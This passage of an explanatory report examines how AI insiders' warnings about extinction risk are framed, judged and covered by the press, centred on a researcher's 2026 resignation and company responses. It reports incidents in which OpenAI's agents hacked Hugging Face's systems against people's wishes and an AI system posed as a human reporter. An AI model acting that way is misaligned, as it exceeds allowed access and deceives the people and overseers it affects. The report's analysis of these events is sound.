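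What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this description, 72% chose the first programme. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the first when told that 400 people would die under it.

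Hubinger's estimate could also be stated in two ways. A chance of just over 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade means a chance of almost 90% that it doesn't, and people might react differently to the two statements.

A frame can also change which policy people support. In research that Entman cites, most Americans backed the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most backed mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. He cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs.

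### Four frames and their remedies

AI insiders have framed the problem in four main ways. The Right to Warn letter was largely about secrecy, and Leike's resignation statement was about a company putting products before safety. Kokotajlo described a reckless race. Coxon combined that race with the prospect of human extinction, which Hinton had raised earlier.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
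|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The public cannot learn what developers know about the risks | Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements, and weak oversight | Companies are silencing people who ought to be free to warn others | Whistleblower protection and duties to disclose |
| Profit before safety | Safety teams lose time, staff and computing power to products | Commercial pressure on managers | Leaders are breaking their promises | New leadership, outside control of safety decisions, or liability for harm |
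| Reckless race | Developers move faster than they think is safe | Fear that a rival will get there first | Taking part is reckless, even for a careful company | A slowdown that binds every developer |
| Human extinction | People could lose control of superintelligence | Nobody knows how to align such a system reliably | No private company has the right to gamble with everyone's lives | A halt until someone can show that it is safe to continue |

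These remedies address different problems. Strong whistleblower protection would reduce secrecy, but companies could keep racing openly. OpenAI could have resolved much of Leike's complaint on its own by giving his team the computing power it had promised. Someone who thinks the main problem is a race would expect a company that did this to fall behind a less careful rival, and so would want a rule that applied to both.

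The race and extinction frames are easy to confuse because Coxon used them together. A single developer with honest managers, plenty of time and no competitors would not be in a race. But if nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, that developer could still cause a catastrophe by building one.

Some of the remedies work against each other. An agreement between rivals to slow down is an obvious answer to a race, but anyone who thinks the companies put profit first may see it as a cartel. Publishing details of internal research would reduce secrecy but might help competitors catch up. People can also use the idea of a race to argue for going faster, since winning would end it. According to Coxon, his colleagues at Anthropic reasoned this way when they decided that they had to get there first.

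Entman noted that a frame need not contain all four parts. If an insider leaves one vague, a politician can supply it. Coxon gave few details of the temporary ban he mentioned, but Bernie Sanders already had a bill to ban superintelligence. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, reports that Sanders told the BBC's "Newsnight" one would have to be a "moron" to ignore such warnings from the experts themselves. Sanders was using the insiders' expertise about the problem to support his own remedy.

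### Rogue agents or careless engineers?

Ball thinks the usual descriptions of AI incidents put the blame in the wrong place. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the safeguards that normally prevent hacking were off during the test, and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company simply lacked proper security. Ball adds that staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

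If carelessness caused the attack, the natural remedies are security standards, inspections and fines. If the model's own behaviour caused it, they are better methods of control or a halt to building more capable systems. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed a similar choice of emphasis in a report that OpenAI had commissioned from an independent agency about the attack. The report described the agents in office language, with coordinators, recruiters and workstreams. Nerlich objected that it never treated OpenAI as a "principal investigator" with professional and ethical obligations.

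The two explanations are compatible. Better security would have stopped the attack, and OpenAI was responsible for its security. But a developer whose models knowingly act against people's wishes, as these agents seem to have done, has a problem even when its security is good, because a single lapse could allow an attack.

### Why people believe insiders

In the 1950s Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale divided a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Insiders appear to have both, since they have worked on the systems and often lose something by talking about them. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of research, found that highly credible sources generally persuade people more than less credible ones, although under some conditions high credibility reduces persuasion.

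In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, participants read an argument about how strict the courts should be, which came from either a criminal or a respected public official. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for leniency, which would have benefited him, but about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses the experiment to illustrate a tendency to trust people who have nothing to gain.

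In an experiment published in 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at the reasoning behind this effect. Wood also describes the experiment in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The description was balanced enough to leave participants neutral. They then read a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who favoured the environmental side.

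The speech always took the same side, but some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with industry, and others that he had worked with environmental groups. In some versions he spoke to company workers, and in others to a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

When the lawyer told an audience what it wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, and he persuaded them less. They suspected what Eagly and her colleagues called a reporting bias, meaning that he might not be saying what he believed. When his speech matched his environmental background, participants thought he was sincere but still found him less persuasive. They suspected a knowledge bias, meaning that his background had distorted his view of the facts. He was more persuasive when he contradicted his audience or his own past, because participants then assumed that the evidence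 had convinced him.

Resigning from an AI company mainly removes the suspicion that a person isn't saying what they believe (a reporting bias). The equity that Kokotajlo risked and Coxon gave up is a good reason to think both were sincere, but their beliefs could still rest on one-sided information (a knowledge bias).

The experiment also suggests why the same warning can impress some listeners more than others. People who think all AI engineers are enthusiasts will be surprised to hear one predict disaster, and may conclude that he has seen something terrible. Listeners who know that Anthropic was founded by people worried about AI will be less surprised, and may attribute the prediction to his background.

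Later experiments have found that speakers with no stake in an issue persuade people about as well as those who speak against their own interest. An academic with no ties to the industry may therefore be as convincing as an engineer who has given up a fortune. Wood also suspected that speaking against expectations would help less when the speaker's position was very far from the listener's, since the listener might assume the speaker was biased. The claim that AI could kill everyone within ten years is very far from what many people believe.

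### An invented example: counting resignations

The experiments measured what persuades people, which may differ from what ought to persuade them. A resignation is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more likely when the danger is large than when it is small. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that the leading developers employ 5,000 people. Suppose also that an average of 2.5 of them would publicly resign over safety each year if the danger from AI were small, because a few people in any large group will become alarmed, and that the average would be 10 if the danger were large. If people decide independently, the number of resignations each year roughly follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the probability of a given number of rare events. With an average of λ a year, the probability of exactly *k* resignations is λ^*k* ×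 e^(−λ) / *k*!.

| Public resignations in a year | Probability if the danger is small | Probability if the danger is large | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.00005 | Small danger, by about 1,800 to 1 |
| At least one | 0.92 | Nearly 1 | Large danger, by about 1.1 to 1 |
| Exactly eight | 0.003 | 0.11 | Large danger, by about 36 to 1 |

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is large, learning that at least one person has resigned should raise that estimate only to about 11%, because with 5,000 employees, at least one resignation was likely whether or not the danger was large. If they learn that exactly eight people have resigned, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 80%. A single resignation can dominate the news for a week, but the number of resignations is much more informative, and reporters seldom include it.

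The figure of 36 to 1 depends heavily on the resignations being independent. Suppose that every person who decides alone to resign prompts three others to follow. Eight resignations would then come from two independent decisions. With the same yearly averages, they would favour the large danger by only about 2.5 to 1, and the person who started at 10% should end at about 21%. Real insiders do influence one another. The thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter acted together, so it would be a mistake to count them as thirteen separate warnings.

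In the example, a year without a single public resignation would be excellent evidence that the danger was small if staff were free to speak. Contracts like OpenAI's old exit papers would make it much weaker evidence, because they could have kept people quiet however large the danger was.

### Do insiders simply share a subculture?

Many insiders who warn about extinction know one another, use the same vocabulary and have read the same books. Ball points out in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that their arguments are not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many of them in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An employee who accepted these arguments before joining a company did not learn them from its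 secret research. Kokotajlo, for example, was writing forecasts about AI before he worked at OpenAI.

Ball goes further, arguing that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. On this view, the warnings are part of the myth, because only a genius could create something so dangerous. The linguist Emily Bender, Gebru's coauthor, has likewise criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

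Coxon's own remark about "excessive paranoia" inside the companies gives the objection some support, because a group that exaggerates the threat from its rivals may exaggerate other threats too.

In the invented example, if a worried subculture raised the expected number of resignations under a small danger from 2.5 to 8, while the number under a large danger stayed at 10, eight resignations would become slight evidence of a small danger instead of evidence of a large one.

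But people can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. Doctors, for example, agree that smoking causes cancer because they have read the same studies. Outsiders can check those studies, but much of what AI insiders have seen remains secret.

The objection is also weaker against those who changed their minds. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks and became publicly alarmed only when they improved faster than he had expected. Ball reports that he told "Newsnight" on September 9 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". His agreement carries some weight because he belongs to neither company. But his judgement was hardly new, since he had been issuing similar warnings for three years.

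In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Nelson found that on factual questions, people gain more confidence from the agreement of someone unlike themselves. This makes sense, because people with similar backgrounds may have made the same mistake. By this standard, Coxon's warning deserves a little more weight than one from a colleague who took a safety job because he was already worried. A warning from an engineer who had long dismissed the subject would deserve even more.

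### Does alarm advertise the product?

Critics of the AI companies use the term "criti-hype" for talk of catastrophe that makes a product sound powerful. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, coined it in 2021. Vinsel was mainly attacking critics outside the industry who took its inflated promises at face value and turned them into warnings.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an opinion piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, applies the word to Coxon and Hubinger. He argues that frightening predictions bring the companies publicity that other businesses would pay a great deal for. He says that when he hears of a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or whether a share sale is approaching. He has a similar doubt about calls for regulation, which could raise costs for smaller rivals. He still considers the risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking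 critical infrastructure to be very real, and complains that constant exaggeration makes it harder to take seriously.

Coxon answered that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, which addresses his motive but not the effect of his words. Ball believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks their alarm may still work as a kind of salesmanship. An investor could read that AI might overpower humanity and conclude mainly that it must be worth a lot of money.

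OpenAI spent years making departing employees promise not to disparage it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies welcome this advertising from their staff. The promise covered every kind of criticism, so OpenAI may have disliked complaints about its management while welcoming dramatic claims about its technology. Coxon made both in the same posts, which accused OpenAI of recklessness and described the power of future systems.

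The charge fits executives better than people who have resigned. Executives usually hold large amounts of stock, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. A claim that helps a company's share price can still be true, but the speaker's financial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond their word. On some points that evidence exists. For example, Jones goes too far in saying there is no evidence for self-improving AI, because OpenAI's researchers already use Codex in training its successors. People still direct that work, but it is a step in the direction Coxon described.

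### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Ball would rather have lawmakers deal with fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, who argues that claims about existential threats can act as a smokescreen for such problems, whether or not anyone intends them to. Jones adds bias and environmental damage to the list.

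Entman described one way this can happen. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued about whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Hardly any proposed negotiations between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat the idea as news. It therefore won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A debate about whether to slow AI down or race ahead could push copyright and fraud aside in much the same way.

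Insiders have also spoken about present harms. Gebru's paper discussed racist and sexist training data, Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law, and Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT. But the warning that spread furthest was about extinction, which supports the critics' view of what gets attention. The claim that hearing this warning makes people care less about fraud or bias is separate, and researchers can test it by experiment.

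Whether addressing future harms from AI conflicts in practice with addressing present ones depends on the remedy. Independent auditors could check a model for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and whistleblower protection could help people who report either problem. A ban on superintelligence would not help victims of fraud committed with today's models, and lawmakers who spent a year on such a ban and did nothing more would have neglected them.

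### Can people who build AI see further ahead?

CNN asked Coxon how AI might bring about human extinction, and he pointed to the hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball wrote that he could have made up the same story, since it involved no inside knowledge. He also thought that Hubinger had no basis for his figure of 10%, and wondered why nobody asked how Hubinger had reached it.

Any figure for the probability of human extinction must rest on judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate it from, but that is no reason to refuse to give one. Forecasters who make many predictions can earn a little more trust in their next estimate by showing that the events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can build up such a record on extinction. Hubinger's number is useful as a precise statement of how worried he is, but listeners need his reasons before they adopt it as their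 own.

Prominent people in technology have often been wrong about the future. Jones recalls that Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and that Elon Musk predicted about fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten. Ball mentions the claim by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which drug developers find hard to believe. These were optimistic forecasts from people with something to promote, so they are not closely comparable to warnings from people who have resigned. But they show that people who build a technology can misjudge its effects on the world.

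Insiders have the greatest advantage in predicting the near future. Someone who has used an unreleased model knows what the public will probably see in a few months, and can describe problems that its developer has not fixed. This knowledge helps much less in predicting what will happen by 2036, which also depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how governments respond.

If building AI gives people little insight into the distant future, the industry's reassurances are as doubtful as its warnings. Ball is consistent in doubting both Hubinger and Hassabis, but his doubts leave the size of the danger unknown. An insider who wants to persuade a sceptic would do better to describe what a model did in a recent test, and how its developer reacted, than to offer another estimate of the chance that everyone will die.

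## What do news outlets add to an insider's account, and what do they check?

Most people learn what an insider said from a news outlet, which may have spent weeks checking the account or done little more than pass it on. Thorough reporters decide which of the insider's claims matter, look for documents and other witnesses, and ask the company for its side. Editors, and sometimes lawyers, then cut whatever the outlet can't support. Publication gives the insider an audience that very few could reach alone, although Coxon did so with seven posts.

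Asking a company for a reply is useful even when the reply is wrong, because it commits the company to a statement that later evidence can contradict. In 2024, Microsoft's denial made Kokotajlo's story about GPT-4 in India look weak. When Microsoft later changed its account, the denial made the company look worse. Outlets can also be wrong to cut testimony. CBS held back its interview with Wigand because its lawyers feared a lawsuit, although nobody had shown that he was mistaken.

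### Three routes to the public

Vox's May 2024 reporting on OpenAI's exit contracts relied on documents. By the second story, Kelsey Piper had the company's papers and could compare them with Altman's apology, so readers no longer had to take a former employee's word. Companies also find it harder to dismiss a question about the wording of a clause than a general complaint about their culture. But this kind of reporting is slow, someone has to risk handing over the documents, and a contract seldom shows why the company wrote it that way.

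Producers can confirm that an interview guest worked where they claim. If the programme is live, almost everything else depends on the guest's honesty and the host's preparation. In one television appearance, Coxon asked viewers to imagine a million drones suddenly activating all over the world. An editor with a day to review the claim could have asked how an AI system would gain control of the drones, and whether he had seen any model come close. A live host has a few seconds to think of such questions, and the company is usually not there to answer.

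In September 2026, Coxon's account reached tens of millions of screens before most newsrooms had reported on it. The *Wall Street Journal* had interviewed him beforehand, but many outlets worked from the posts he wrote himself, which were popular enough to be news regardless of their merits. The sentence "A former Anthropic researcher says AI could kill everyone by 2030" is accurate even if the prediction is baseless, so a newsroom can publish it after checking only who he is and what he wrote. A hundred outlets can do the same without anyone examining the prediction, and their audiences may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

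| | Investigation based on documents | Live or lightly edited interview | Social media post that broadcasters pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the material | The reporter, from what sources provide | The host and the guest | The insider, and then the users who share it |
| What an outlet usually checks before the public sees it | Whether the documents are genuine and support the story | The guest's identity and employment | Nothing |
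| When the company can reply | Usually before publication | Sometimes in a statement, often only afterwards | After the post has spread |
| What the audience can judge | The wording of the documents | The guest's answers to questions | The insider's exact words |

Posting on social media has a clear advantage for insiders because no news outlet can suppress what they say. A network's lawyer could have cancelled an interview with Coxon, but the posts would still have been there.

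### Complaints about the September coverage

Several journalists thought their own profession had handled Coxon badly. Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepted that anxiety about AI was rational but called the ten days of conversation after Coxon's posts "absurd and irresponsible". Both criticisms are compatible with taking the danger seriously.

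In Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), a media columnist argued that the journalists covering AI had little idea how serious the threat was. The columnist doubted that reporters who covered everything from politics to war could judge it when experts disagreed. The column did not accuse most of the media of joining the doomsayers, but it blamed the volume of stories for a sense of impending crisis. Television had "raced to put" the former employee "on the air", and Fox had taken part, with its anchor Bret Baier interviewing him.

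The columnist quoted the remark about a million drones and added only, "Scary indeed." A political reporter can't estimate the chance of extinction, as the columnist says, but reporters often cover disputes they can't settle, such as whether a new drug is safe, by finding out what evidence each side has. A reporter with no technical training could have established that Coxon did pretraining research and had spent four months at Anthropic, and could have asked the company which of the summer's incidents it admitted.

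The harshest attack came from the technology writer Karl Bode, whose *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accused the press of repeating the industry's exaggerations. He thought talk of doom helped companies overstate what their software could do, win laws that protected them from competitors, and distance their executives from bad decisions. He argued that news outlets went along because the story brought them clicks without requiring them to challenge anyone powerful. He particularly objected that the New York Times had presented Coxon's resignation to listeners as a "rebellion" that would "change everything", although Coxon had offered no evidence.

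Bode is right that Coxon had no documents, and the word "rebellion" suggests more than a man resigning after four months. But Bode describes the warning inaccurately. He wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software had become sentient, escaped control, begun improving itself and was considering whether to kill everyone, and he called this demonstrably false. Coxon's argument did not require sentience and was mostly about future systems. Models had also escaped in a limited sense, in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported that summer.

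Bode complained that no interviewer asked Coxon how he had voted. This mattered to Bode because Coxon had praised President Trump's deal-making on Fox News and agreed with Trump that predictions of climate disaster were overplayed. The answer might have helped viewers judge Coxon's political advice, but they would have learned little about Anthropic from it. Bode had a stronger complaint that reporters ignored the government's own preparations. Bode wrote that the administration had fired the officials responsible for cybersecurity preparedness. Reporters could have checked this easily, and it would have been relevant to any story about AI systems that hack.

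Research on ordinary AI coverage gives his broader charge mixed support. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed articles from three leading American daily newspapers and found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to current uses of AI than to speculation about the future. Articles were more positive, however, when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. By comparison, the September coverage was unusually concerned with the future. The finding about developers also suggests that interviewing any insider alone is risky, although Vicsek and colleagues studied enthusiasm for products and did not test whether an unaccompanied critic makes coverage more alarming.

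In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) was still complaining in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner* that people who warn about AI never seem to name a project or company to shut down, or a person to punish. Interviewers could have asked them for names.

### What careful interviewers found out

Coxon's interviews were most informative when he had to separate what he had seen from what he feared. He admitted to Axios, for example, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which people who read only the posts could not have known. His answers to Anderson Cooper clarified the timing of his warning, and Megyn Kelly asked about his politics.

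None of this required the interviewer to understand how a language model works. An interviewer can ask any insider whether they were present, who else was, and which document would prove the claim. If the insider makes a forecast, it is useful to ask what they expect to happen first and what would make them less worried. If Coxon had named one event that he expected by the end of 2027, viewers could have used it to judge him later.

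Outlets should usually verify an allegation of misconduct before they broadcast it, since a false one can ruin someone's reputation and more work may turn up the evidence. Requiring verification makes less sense for a forecast. Nobody can verify a prediction of catastrophe until it is too late to act on it, so a newsroom that insisted on proof could never report one in time.

Publicizing a warning can also produce evidence. Colleagues can confirm or contradict it; Evan Hubinger, for example, agreed with Coxon within a day or so. Legislators who hear it can demand records that journalists can't obtain. In 2024 the New York Times printed Kokotajlo's secondhand claim about the test in India together with Microsoft's denial, and other journalists later found good evidence for the claim. If the newspaper had waited for proof, the claim might never have reached anyone who could check it.

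But the same policy gave Blake Lemoine a worldwide audience for a claim that almost every expert rejected. Outlets can reduce the harm from mistaken warnings by saying which parts are unverified and how many qualified people disagree. An on-screen "whistleblower" label increases that harm, because many viewers will assume the guest has exposed specific wrongdoing.

### Fear overtakes excitement

CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients, looked at a broader sample than the coverage the critics were reacting to. Its researchers Jennifer Sanchis and Vera Santos studied 3,481 articles published from July to September 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets, mostly countries. According to Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, fear and concern made up 38% of the "emotional signals" in the September coverage, against 32% for excitement. It was the first time fear had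 led in CARMA's series, whose data begin in 2025.

Excitement had not fallen, however. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) put excitement at 31% for the first half of 2026, trust at 26% and fear at 25%, with anger and indifference making up the rest. If CARMA used the same five categories in September, fear rose 13 points, while the combined share of trust, anger and indifference fell from 44% to 30%.

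Most coverage had not turned hostile either. Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, positive articles fell from 47% to 32% of the total, while articles that CARMA rated as balanced rose from 12% to 32%. Negative and purely factual articles together made up the rest, falling from 41% to 36%. Articles still presented AI as an opportunity more often than as a risk, by 59% to 41%, compared with 72% to 28% in 2025.

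These figures are hard to assess because they depend heavily on how CARMA classified the articles. The first-half report's list of parameters gives the numbers of outlets, markets and articles, but not how CARMA picked about a thousand articles a month from 500 outlets, or whether people or software decided that an article expressed fear. The same article can look fearful to one reader and balanced to another, so the study should also report how often two coders working separately agreed.

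The sample also changed between editions. CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?* covered 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025, and the report on the first half of 2026 covered 6,006 from 45. Sanchis found that European outlets portrayed the risks of AI as more severe than outlets elsewhere did, so a sample with more European articles would seem more fearful even if no outlet had changed its tone.

Chance could account for part of fear's six-point lead. If about 1,160 articles, a third of the quarter's total, appeared in September, and if CARMA chose them at random and each carried one emotional signal, the margin of error on that lead would be roughly five points either way. Fear probably did lead, but by anywhere from about one point to eleven.

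CARMA linked the change in coverage to the Hugging Face attack, which it said had turned the loss of human control from a hypothetical risk into a reported event. This is plausible, but the attack became public in July and the 38% figure is for September, when Coxon resigned and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Weekly figures could help separate these events. The attack would be the better explanation if fear jumped in late July and stayed high, while a jump after September 8 would point to Coxon and the news that followed.

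Some of the caution is also much older. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman (2026) used language models to infer the moral of 12,924 English-language news articles about AI published since 2022. North American outlets leaned more towards cautionary stories than outlets in China, India and the Middle East did, so American reporters were already used to telling this kind of story when they covered Coxon.

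The CARMA data also lend Bode's argument some support, which he did not cite. In the first half of 2026, chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage and generated the coverage most favourable to AI, although they were among the sources the public trusted least. Academics were the most trusted source. Outlets that rely so heavily on executives have good reason to interview former employees, and even more reason to interview academics.

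### Who booked the interviews?

On September 24 the technology publication Pirate Wires challenged Coxon's account of how he became famous. Its X post announcing the story, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), said he had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisation. But unnamed sources had told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source, whom Pirate Wires said had direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

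The next day the conservative site RedState repeated the charge in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). "Receipts" in the headline implies documentary proof, but Pirate Wires had attributed its claims to unnamed sources. Editors may know that such sources are reliable, but readers have less basis for judging them than for judging Coxon, who gave his name.

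The date and exact wording of Coxon's denial matter because he might have written the posts alone and accepted help a day later, when hundreds of producers wanted to speak to him. A denial made before he accepted help could have been true. The claim about Soares is more serious, because if DEY. arranged those interviews in advance, it probably knew what Coxon was about to do. Emails between the firm and television producers could settle both points.

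If the report is right and Coxon denied an arrangement that already existed, he misled the public about something it had reason to care about. People would have reason to be more sceptical of claims for which he is the only witness, such as how his colleagues talked in private, but not of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI admitted, or Hubinger's estimate, which Hubinger gave himself. The booking of interviews does not show that anyone paid Coxon, wrote his posts or changed his mind.

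Professional help is common in these cases. Frances Haugen worked with a public relations firm run by Bill Burton, a former spokesman for Barack Obama, and Facebook's defenders emphasized this. It made little difference to her evidence, because the contents of Facebook's documents didn't depend on who arranged her interviews. Coxon was more vulnerable to this kind of attack because he was asking people to trust him.

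The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) had made a broader accusation nine days before Pirate Wires, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He said that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological movement before joining OpenAI, and that the publicity was part of the movement's well-rehearsed media strategy. The movement, effective altruism, tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger. Goertzel, who wants to build human-level AI himself, still thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

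If Goertzel is right about Coxon's background, outlets misled people by presenting him as an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work. Someone who was already worried when he started the job may have noticed mainly what confirmed his worry. Reporters could have checked this before the first broadcast by asking Coxon when he formed his views and looking for his earlier writing.

Companies manage the press too, usually with far more money. Everything-PR's *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Altman* (2026) describes how a publicist told Vanity Fair's editor that two minutes remained, just as Altman faced a hard question. In April, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reported that an employee of the advocacy group Encode had received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", apparently an AI system posing as a reporter for a site that attacked critics of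 the AI industry. The article linked the site to Targeted Victory, a firm at the centre of what it called OpenAI's $125 million political operation, and said that OpenAI's super PAC appeared to be funding the site. Tyler Johnston, who wrote the article, is also an opponent of OpenAI. He runs the Midas Project, one of the two groups behind the OpenAI Files.

### What the outlets stand to gain

News organisations have their own financial dealings with the AI companies that insiders accuse. These companies want to use news articles, and publishers have responded by selling them licences, suing them, or both.

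| Outlet | Insider story | Financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| Vox | OpenAI's exit contracts, May 2024 | Vox Media announced a licence deal with OpenAI a week after the second story |
| New York Times | Kokotajlo and Balaji, 2024 | It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and agreed to license its work to Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, in 2025 |
| Wall Street Journal | Coxon's first interview, September 2026 | Its owner, News Corp, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years |
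| Axios | Coxon interview, September 2026 | OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to help pay for Axios newsrooms in four cities |
| Wired | Coxon interview, September 2026 | Its owner, Condé Nast, signed a licence deal with OpenAI in August 2024 |

A publisher has a reason to go easy on an AI developer that licenses its work and to be tough on one it is suing. The New York Times had the most obvious conflict when it interviewed Suchir Balaji, because his argument that OpenAI had broken copyright law was also the newspaper's argument in court. The following month, the newspaper's lawyers named him in a filing as someone likely to have relevant documents. The article mentioned the lawsuit, as readers would want, and the conflict does not make Balaji's account wrong.

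Vox's case is some evidence that a deal need not stop critical reporting. Its parent company was presumably close to an agreement with OpenAI while Piper was publishing some of the most damaging stories about OpenAI. When the deal became public, Piper said she was frustrated that the parent company had not consulted its writers. She also said that she had written assurances that nobody would interfere with her work, and that she would quit if they proved false. Such cases can't show whether other outlets dropped stories or never began them, because outsiders can't see an investigation that an editor quietly discouraged.

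Ownership can create a conflict of interest even without a licensing deal. David Ellison took control of CBS's parent company in 2025. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which agreed that year to sell OpenAI a reported $300 billion of computing capacity. So when CBS interviewed a critic of OpenAI, its owner's family had a large stake in OpenAI's success. CBS had a similar conflict when it was deciding whether to air its interview with Wigand, because its chairman's son ran a tobacco company.

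Vox, Axios and the *Wall Street Journal* have added notes about their OpenAI deals to articles about the company. These notes are much better than no disclosure, but someone who sees only a clip on social media will not see a note at the bottom of an article. An interview host could disclose the same facts aloud in ten seconds, before the first question.

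## How have AI companies responded?

Before 2026, AI companies usually answered insiders with a denial or a short statement of confidence in their own safety work. By contrast, four days after Jacob Coxon's posts, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, all publicly supported some kind of slowdown. But within a month of the posts, OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers after investigating how they handled sensitive information.

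### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his views in an essay on September 12 and on television the next day. He told "Sunday Morning" that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A companion article, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, quoted him calling the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

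Coxon had claimed only that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Amodei's word, "lied", is a stronger accusation, and he was well placed to know. But nobody can check it, because he didn't identify a company or a false statement. He probably didn't mean Anthropic, since he wrote in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the company had always worked to inform the public about the risks, even when critics accused it of hype or "doomerism".

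Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

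Neither reason was Coxon's resignation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* noted that the essay came a few days after the resignation, and the outcry may well have affected when Amodei published. But the idea of a slowdown was older. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

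Coxon called Amodei's essay a substantial step, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first proposal, so the company had not yet promised to slow its AI development.

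He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak to make one worthwhile. Studying their alignment, he argued, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The argument has some merit, because researchers can't study deception in a model that is incapable of it, but it also serves Anthropic's interests by justifying everything the company built in the meantime.

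### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic moved quickly to arrange embedded evaluation, announcing a partnership on September 18 with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

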